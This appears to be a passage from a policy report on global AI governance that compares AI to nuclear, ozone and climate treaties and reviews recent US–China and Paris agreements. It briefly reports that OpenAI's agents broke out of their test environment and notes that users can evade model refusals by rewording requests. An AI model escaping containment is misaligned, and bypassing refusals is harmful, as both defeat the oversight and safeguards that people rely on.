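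*Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, from IDSA, an Indian defence institute, notes that Article IV of the NPT neither recognises a right to enrich nor prohibits enrichment. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) take the American side in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. Goodman also finds no explicit right to any particular technology, but thinks the treaty generally permits enrichment that is not for weapons. The United States told other governments in the 1960s that such enrichment was permitted if inspectors could verify it. The two views are compatible because a state can be free to do something that no treaty guarantees.

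Much therefore depends on Iran's conduct. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and Goodman argues that a state that does so loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful. The agency's board again found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran replies that the United States and Israel attacked nuclear facilities that were under inspection. Since their second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA has stopped almost all inspections in the country.

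Proposing a compromise on 5 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the NPT gives countries the right to enrich uranium to 3.75 per cent for civilian purposes. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* noted that the treaty sets no such limit. Iran had accepted a cap of 3.67 per cent in a separate 2015 deal, and later enriched to nearly 60 per cent. On 6 December, Iran's mission in Vienna denied that the NPT or any other binding instrument sets a ceiling of 3 per cent, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

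Iran is right that the NPT sets no numerical limit. The negotiators tied the limit to a country's purpose, so a country can come close to making a bomb while insisting that its purpose is peaceful. The rules the UAE wants against AI tools intended to cause harm would have the same weakness.

Article X of the NPT also allows a member to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", with three months' notice, if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but that this has not disarmed North Korea. Iranian lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill in March 2026, and a parliamentary spokesman said that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", according to the Arms Control Association's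 *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. Members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### The Montreal Protocol: one destination, two timetables

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It divides its members into two classes, but both must eventually stop using these chemicals.

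Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay compliance for ten years, but could not exceed that limit during the delay. For HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but also damage ozone, developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010, then cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. They must stop in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040 for a few uses such as servicing old refrigerators and treating burns.

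Richer countries pay for much of this through a Multilateral Fund, which helps meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance under UNEP's *Article 10*. An incremental cost is what a country spends only because of the protocol, such as to convert a refrigerator factory. If the members cannot reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Neither group can outvote the other, so developing countries have much of the say over the Fund that many of them now want over AI.

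Failure to provide the assistance also has a consequence. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the other members, who cannot start noncompliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the case. The NPT attaches no such consequence to breaking its promise of the "fullest possible exchange".

The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, so a producer outside the protocol would lose most of its export market. But members could exempt a non-member that submitted data and fully complied with the limits, according to the original text reprinted in *Gesetzblatt Teil II Nr. 11* (1989), an East German law gazette. American chip controls offer no comparable exemption to a Chinese AI company, however safe its models are.

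Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Compliance was fairly easy to check, because relatively few factories made the chemicals and scientists could measure them in the air. In 2018 researchers detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Countries could replace the chemicals without giving up refrigeration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to these substitutes, a clear scientific consensus and financial help for developing countries.

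### Climate: from binding classes to self-set targets

In Article 3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed on the "common but differentiated responsibilities" that India still invokes. Developed countries were to take the lead. Poorer countries could therefore use more energy as they grew, but the article did not set how much any country had to cut its emissions.

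The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding targets and set none for China or India. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of that kind a few months earlier, and the United States never ratified the protocol, so the binding targets did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Canada ratified it but withdrew in 2011. Kyoto had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban to discourage countries from staying out.

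In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments gave up on negotiating each other's climate targets. Each member now chooses its own and submits a new one every five years. It must report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. This approach brought in nearly every country, including China and India, but made the targets much less strict. Members aim to keep warming well below 2°C, but the world would probably pass 2°C even if all of them met their current targets. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though it could set its own target.

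Governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions quite well from fuel use. The main problem was that every tonne does harm, and countries had to replace the energy sources their economies ran on. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that figure two years late.

### Where AI differs

Researchers disagree about how far these treaties can guide an agreement on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the ban on chemical weapons, which both rely on inspectors, as the strongest precedents. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of using the IAEA as a model. AI is software, it changes fast, private companies dominate its development, and governments disagree about the danger.

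The most serious difference between AI and nuclear fuel is that the same AI system can serve both civilian and dangerous ends. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent can run a power station but cannot explode, and an inspector can measure the percentage. A model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons, and no single measurement separates the two abilities. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users may get around the refusals just by rewording their requests, whereas turning reactor fuel into weapons material requires physical processing.

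An allowance based on population would also work badly for AI. The Montreal Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person allowed a country of 1.4 billion people about 5,000 times as much as Barbados. That was reasonable because the harm from those chemicals depends on the world total. A per-person limit on computing power would let the larger country train a single enormous model, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Targets like those in the Paris Agreement would have a similar defect, because one lenient target would be enough to allow such a model.

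A treaty cap on the computing power used to train a model would also weaken over time because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would still make models more capable. If these improvements halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one trained with 32 times as much computing power when the treaty began. The quantity of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the cap or agree at the start to let someone else lower it.

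The second option Finke discusses is a council of experts that would decide when members could safely relax the limit, but he expects governments to see its power as a restriction on their sovereignty. He recommends that members fix the limit for a set period and create an organisation to specify the conditions for relaxing it afterwards. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as they can from the NPT.

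Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, the members would have time to stay ahead. But a short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave and race, because the others would have little time to respond. By the estimate Finke uses, the United States is only about seven months ahead of China, so a government could lose its lead during a long notice period.

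Private companies also made CFCs, and governments carried out the Montreal Protocol by regulating them, so the role of private companies in AI is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The largest CFC producer, DuPont, could sell substitutes, which made the limit easier to accept. An AI company could still sell models below a ceiling, but it would have to give up the more capable ones that its investors are funding. Anyone can also copy an AI company's product, which was not true of DuPont's. Hatz reports the view that publishing a model's weights is a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

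Chips are easier to control than models. One study in Hatz's review argues that governments could make AI limits no harder to verify than the nuclear limits they have already managed, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Another warns that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, follows the NPT in leaving many details out of the main text. Each NPT member separately settled the details of its inspections with the IAEA.

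Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Finke argues that countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk, and assumes that any governments willing to negotiate a limit on AI would consider AI comparably dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some of the researchers it reviews do not expect governments to ratify such treaties in the short to medium term, and recommend working through existing institutions instead.

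## Which global risk limits could these governments accept?

A government can accept a limit on AI without giving up any sovereignty. In the 1923 Wimbledon case, about passage through the Kiel Canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by agreeing in a treaty to limit its actions.

In March 1921 an English steamship, the *Wimbledon*, reached the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and the canal's traffic director turned the ship away. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. Germany replied that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have renounced them in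 advance.

In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and declined to treat any treaty promise to act or refrain from acting as an abandonment of sovereignty. Such a promise restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The judges cited the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted restrictions meant to be permanent.

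Sovereignty is therefore a valid objection only to limits imposed on a state without its consent. The United States and China have very little to object to on these grounds, since each can veto any limit that the Security Council tries to impose.

In the judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a clause limiting sovereign rights should be read narrowly where its meaning is in doubt, but not in a way that contradicts its plain words. A treaty against "dangerous" models would therefore let every member argue that its own model was safe, while a numerical limit would leave less room for that argument.

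Germany also had little choice about signing the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies wrote it and threatened to resume the war if Germany refused. International law now voids treaties imposed by unlawful military threats, but generally not those signed under economic pressure. A Gulf government's agreement to a limit would therefore be valid even if the United States had threatened to cut off its supply of chips.

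### What if a state refuses to sign?

The most serious reply to the *Wimbledon* argument is that a state can always withhold its consent, and then everyone else bears the risk it creates. The United States could limit its AI companies without losing any sovereignty, but if it does not want to, Barbados is still exposed to the risk from those companies.

The reply is correct as treaty law, since a state that stays out of a treaty owes its members nothing under it. But states also have duties that don't depend on signing a treaty. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farmland across the American border. The tribunal said that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury. This principle clearly fits an AI system that escapes from a laboratory and does harm abroad.

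It would not work well as a limit, though. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, and it had years of damaged crops to examine. Nobody can produce such evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened. Canada had also agreed to the arbitration, and a government that rejects global governance of AI probably would not.

A rule that nobody may expose a country to a risk without that country's consent would be too broad, because any government could then veto a chemical plant or an airline route near its border. But the opposite rule, in which only the builder's consent counts, is just as hard to defend when the possible harm is the death of most of the people in other countries. Having no treaty in effect adopts this second rule, because it leaves the decision to the builder.

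Other governments can at least put pressure on a state that refuses a limit, by keeping untested models out of their markets and declining to sell it equipment. A government that claims only the freedom to develop AI has no grounds to complain about this, because in Hohfeld's terms a freedom to act does not oblige others not to interfere. China could complain, since it also claims a right against obstruction. In practice, neither China nor the United States depends on others enough for such pressure to stop a project it really wanted, so a global risk limit needs the agreement of both.

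### Six limits and the claims they run into

The five claims about AI rule out very different limits. The table compares the claims with six limits, listed from easiest to hardest to accept. The first two limits would not cap anything by themselves, but stricter limits would depend on them.

| Limit | Claim it collides with | Words that show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident notification** | Exclusive authority, but only if an outside body can demand the information | Kratsios: dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
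| **Shared testing standards** | Equal say, if a few countries write them; exclusive authority, if Washington must apply them | Fu, against "the rules formulated by a small number of countries"; Kratsios: governance "must be local" |
| **Bans on named uses** | Hardly any, if the use is a weapon of mass destruction | The UAE wants rules against AI tools intended to harm other countries |
| **Licensing above a capability or computing threshold** | Exclusive authority; claim against obstruction | Kratsios, against "centralized control"; Dar, against "a new form of gatekeeping" |
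| **Worldwide pause** | Freedom to develop | Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| **Numerical risk ceiling** | Freedom to develop and equal say, once states must divide the total | China: "equal rights"; Jaishankar: "the right of each nation" |

The claim to assistance is left out because it doesn't conflict with any of the six limits. It affects what countries could ask for in return for accepting a limit. A country that gives up building something can ask for access to what others have built, as developing countries asked for money under the Montreal Protocol.

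**Incident notification** has the widest support. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Altman asked for a rapid system to classify them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Investigators would find these far more useful than a short notice, but Washington and Beijing would be much less likely to accept sharing them, since the traces could reveal trade secrets and methods of attack. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks international action might be achievable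 on detecting incidents and sharing information about them.

**Shared testing standards** already have the stated support of China and India. China's July 2026 position paper calls for global standards for testing large models, and Modi asked the G7 for common testing frameworks. American officials prefer standards that industry writes. All three governments could probably accept a voluntary standard, though China would want to help write it. They would start to disagree if failing a test had consequences.

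**Bans on named uses** look easy to agree on because few governments want to defend those uses. Amodei told the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop them by any method, so members would give up nothing by accepting the new ban. The ban would also add little unless it required AI developers to check whether their models can help someone make such weapons and to block that help. The Trump administration has proposed verifying compliance with the Convention, which suggests that it might accept even that requirement. Bans on uses would not cover loss of control, because it is not a purpose for which people use a model.

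**Licensing** could take two forms. An international agency might decide which frontier models companies may train. Kratsios rejected something close to this in 2025 when he spoke of "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Or governments might agree on the threshold and the tests, and each would then license its own companies. The second form leaves authority with national governments and resembles the American order on Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would still need some check that other governments were not issuing licences to every applicant.

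Whether Trump could accept the second form depends partly on one disputed word in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of *robust* regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI. The Turkish state agency reported the phrase as "*globalist* regulation" (Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026)). Opposing "robust" regulation would also rule out strict national licences, while opposing "globalist" regulation would mainly rule out international ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, because Trump had attacked a "globalist scheme" at the UN two months earlier. In Shenzhen he also called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

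**A worldwide pause** would directly conflict with the freedom to develop AI, and Kratsios has said that rapid progress does not justify one. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping would fully apply to a pause on all large training runs, but much less to one that covered only models more capable than today's best.

### How an equal right turns into a dispute over shares

A numerical risk ceiling is the most direct form of global risk limit and the hardest to reconcile with a right that every country holds. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that the risks are independent, so an accident in one country does not change the likelihood of an accident in another.

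Suppose each state that develops frontier AI adds a 0.1 per cent chance of global catastrophe per year. With *n* such states, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. If governments agree on a global ceiling of 0.5 per cent a year and divide it equally, each state's share is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^(1/*n*).

| States developing frontier AI | Total yearly risk at 0.1% each | Equal share under a 0.5% ceiling |
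|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.2% | about 0.25% |
| 5 | about 0.5% | about 0.10% |
| 10 | about 1.0% | about 0.05% |

If only two states develop AI, each could run a programme two and a half times as risky as the present one and stay within the global limit. Five states running programmes at the present level of risk would reach it. If a sixth wanted to start, the others would have to either refuse, denying it the right they exercise themselves, or make their own programmes safer to let it in. With ten states, each would have to halve its programme's risk.

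Up to the fifth state, "every country has an equal right to develop AI" was a claim about what each may do. From the sixth on, it is a claim to part of a fixed total, and one country's part comes out of another's. Nothing in the phrase "equal rights" determines how large the parts should be. Governments could divide the ceiling in at least three ways, each of them equal by some measure:

- **By state.** Each of the 193 UN members gets about 0.0026 per cent, roughly a fortieth of what one programme needs. Nobody could build alone, and Barbados could trade its share for access to whatever others built with it. This fits sovereign equality best.
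- **By population.** India and China get nearly 0.09 per cent each and the United States about 0.02 per cent, so the American programme would have to become five times safer. This fits India's argument that the countries with the most users should have the most influence.
- **By existing programme.** Each state that already develops frontier AI keeps its 0.1 per cent, and newcomers divide what is left. The United States would presumably prefer this, and Singh's objection to the nuclear treaty would apply to it word for word.

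Governments could dispute the level of the ceiling in the same way. A yearly risk of 0.5 per cent adds up to about 9.5 per cent over twenty years. A government whose companies earn most of the profits might accept that risk, while one that gets slightly cheaper software in return might not.

Safer methods would ease the dispute more than any formula for dividing the permitted risk among states. If each programme's risk fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, about fifty states could develop frontier AI under the same ceiling. A leading country that wants to keep its programme while respecting other states' right to one therefore has a reason to share its safety knowledge, even with competitors.

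Real risks would not be independent. If ten states copied the same flawed method, their failures would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one failure would be lower than in the table. Competition raises that chance, because a state that fears losing a race may skip tests and push its own risk well above 0.1 per cent. Nobody can yet estimate these figures reliably, so a treaty would more likely set a threshold for computing power or capability. The same dispute would return if the treaty also limited how many projects could exceed that threshold.

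### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have accepted far less than any of this. Their presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far.

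The Lima statement bans a specific use of AI, and both governments could accept it easily because neither wanted software to launch its missiles. It has no verification provisions, and adding them would be hard. An inspector who saw an officer press the button could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or simply followed a program's advice. According to the Asia Society, the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, so the two countries had to start again.

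The United States and China agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman described them as "two leading AI powers" with a duty to improve AI governance together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first session took place around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting the kind of guardrails under discussion (Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026)).

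Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of the September summit. The seventh establishes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is worded almost identically but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

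Both governments thus accepted a form of incident notification, the first limit in the table. But neither version of the text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or requires the other side to respond. For example, neither version makes clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment. The channel's value will depend on whether officials use it to report incidents that embarrass their own country.

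The results of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to establish. The written accounts come from China. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's view, not a joint commitment. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language account, Trump proposes more cooperation on superintelligence, alongside farm products and energy. Neither account mentions an agreement on military AI or the AI Dialogue session due that month.

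The firmer claims come only from what American officials said afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in any "military decisions" the technology makes, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he gave a weaker version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first version would cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

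BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more general agreement on "minimum guardrails", but says Trump and Xi did not discuss what superintelligence means. Without a definition, it is difficult to set limits on it. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, because a promise to keep a human involved does not slow anyone's research.

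In these agreements, neither government has yet given up any of its freedom, in Hohfeld's sense, to *develop* AI. Both have accepted restraints on a few uses and a way to talk when something goes wrong.

### The Paris Call

Ten days before Shenzhen, President Macron gathered a smaller group of governments and companies that went somewhat further. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's principle that AI governance must be local. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards that keep pace with the technology.

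Six countries, including France and Canada, signed Macron's Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and a company could decline a test by saying it was not appropriate.

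The list of signatories is more interesting than the promises because it includes American companies, which accepted shared testing from a group that their own government had not joined. Claims about sovereignty did not prevent this, because a company has no sovereignty to defend. Other governments can therefore arrange testing with American companies without Washington's participation, but Washington could still block it. The US government, which cut off Anthropic's foreign users within hours in June, could forbid the company to show its next model to a French evaluator.

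### Two tests in 2027

Britain wants to put international AI standards on the G20 agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

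The G20 is a useful place to try this because the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia all belong to it. It works by consensus, so any of them can remove a sentence. Human control and incident disclosure should stay in the text, since Trump and Xi have accepted versions of both. If "independent checks" also stays, and someone other than the developer's own government does the checking, the United States will have accepted something it has refused since 2025. If the checks become "voluntary", as almost everything did in New Delhi, the Compact will add little to what the companies have already promised.

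On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres also called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote without the United States, but it would be a recommendation, like the 2024 resolutions. Tony Oweke, who helped create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that those bodies could gain more power only at a review next year or in 2028. But member states can propose a new resolution at any time. Oweke thinks that persuading the American government to put any faith in the UN will be "an extremely uphill task".

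### Would an American–Chinese agreement be enough?

The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad, a former member of the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their host governments can slow AI down. If that is right, a limit that the United States and China accepted would at once achieve most of what a global limit could. Two governments can also bargain faster than 193, and each already watches the other closely. If they capped the most capable models and kept to the cap, people everywhere would immediately be safer, including in countries that nobody had consulted.

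Third countries seem to have little reason to object if two states restrain themselves, since this takes nothing from Nigeria or Brazil. Mottley's principle that every state should have an opportunity to shape the rules is about rules that apply to everyone.

But an agreement between two states is enough only while other states' programmes add little to the risk. In the illustrative example, if the American and Chinese programmes became perfectly safe and the other eight carried on, the total risk would still be about 0.8 per cent a year, well above the ceiling. The other eight are not yet at the frontier, but cheaper training, openly published models and new data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia could bring them there. The two governments would eventually want others to stop at the same point.

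A treaty between two states cannot bind a third, so Washington and Beijing would have to persuade or pressure the others. Together they control most of the supply of chips and rare earths, so the pressure could be severe. That would revive every objection in the table. Fu's complaint about rules made by a few countries would apply to China as one of those few. India could call the limits discriminatory, as it has called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968, and Pakistan could object to the two countries as gatekeepers.

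The two governments might also set the limit too high. Together they answer to only about a fifth of the world's population, so they have reason to accept more risk than everyone else would, much as Washington does on its own. They might even agree to divide the whole limit between themselves. In the example, each could then take 0.25 per cent, more than double its present risk, and the first newcomer would push the total over the limit as soon as it started.

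American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1967. Other governments then demanded changes, including the promise to negotiate on disarmament. An AI agreement could begin the same way if the United States and China left other countries room to develop AI under the agreed limit, published their tests and let later members vote on how to apply them. China has said that it wants such rules to be inclusive. The United States would have to let countries that it could outbuild, outspend and cut off from chips vote on what American companies may train.
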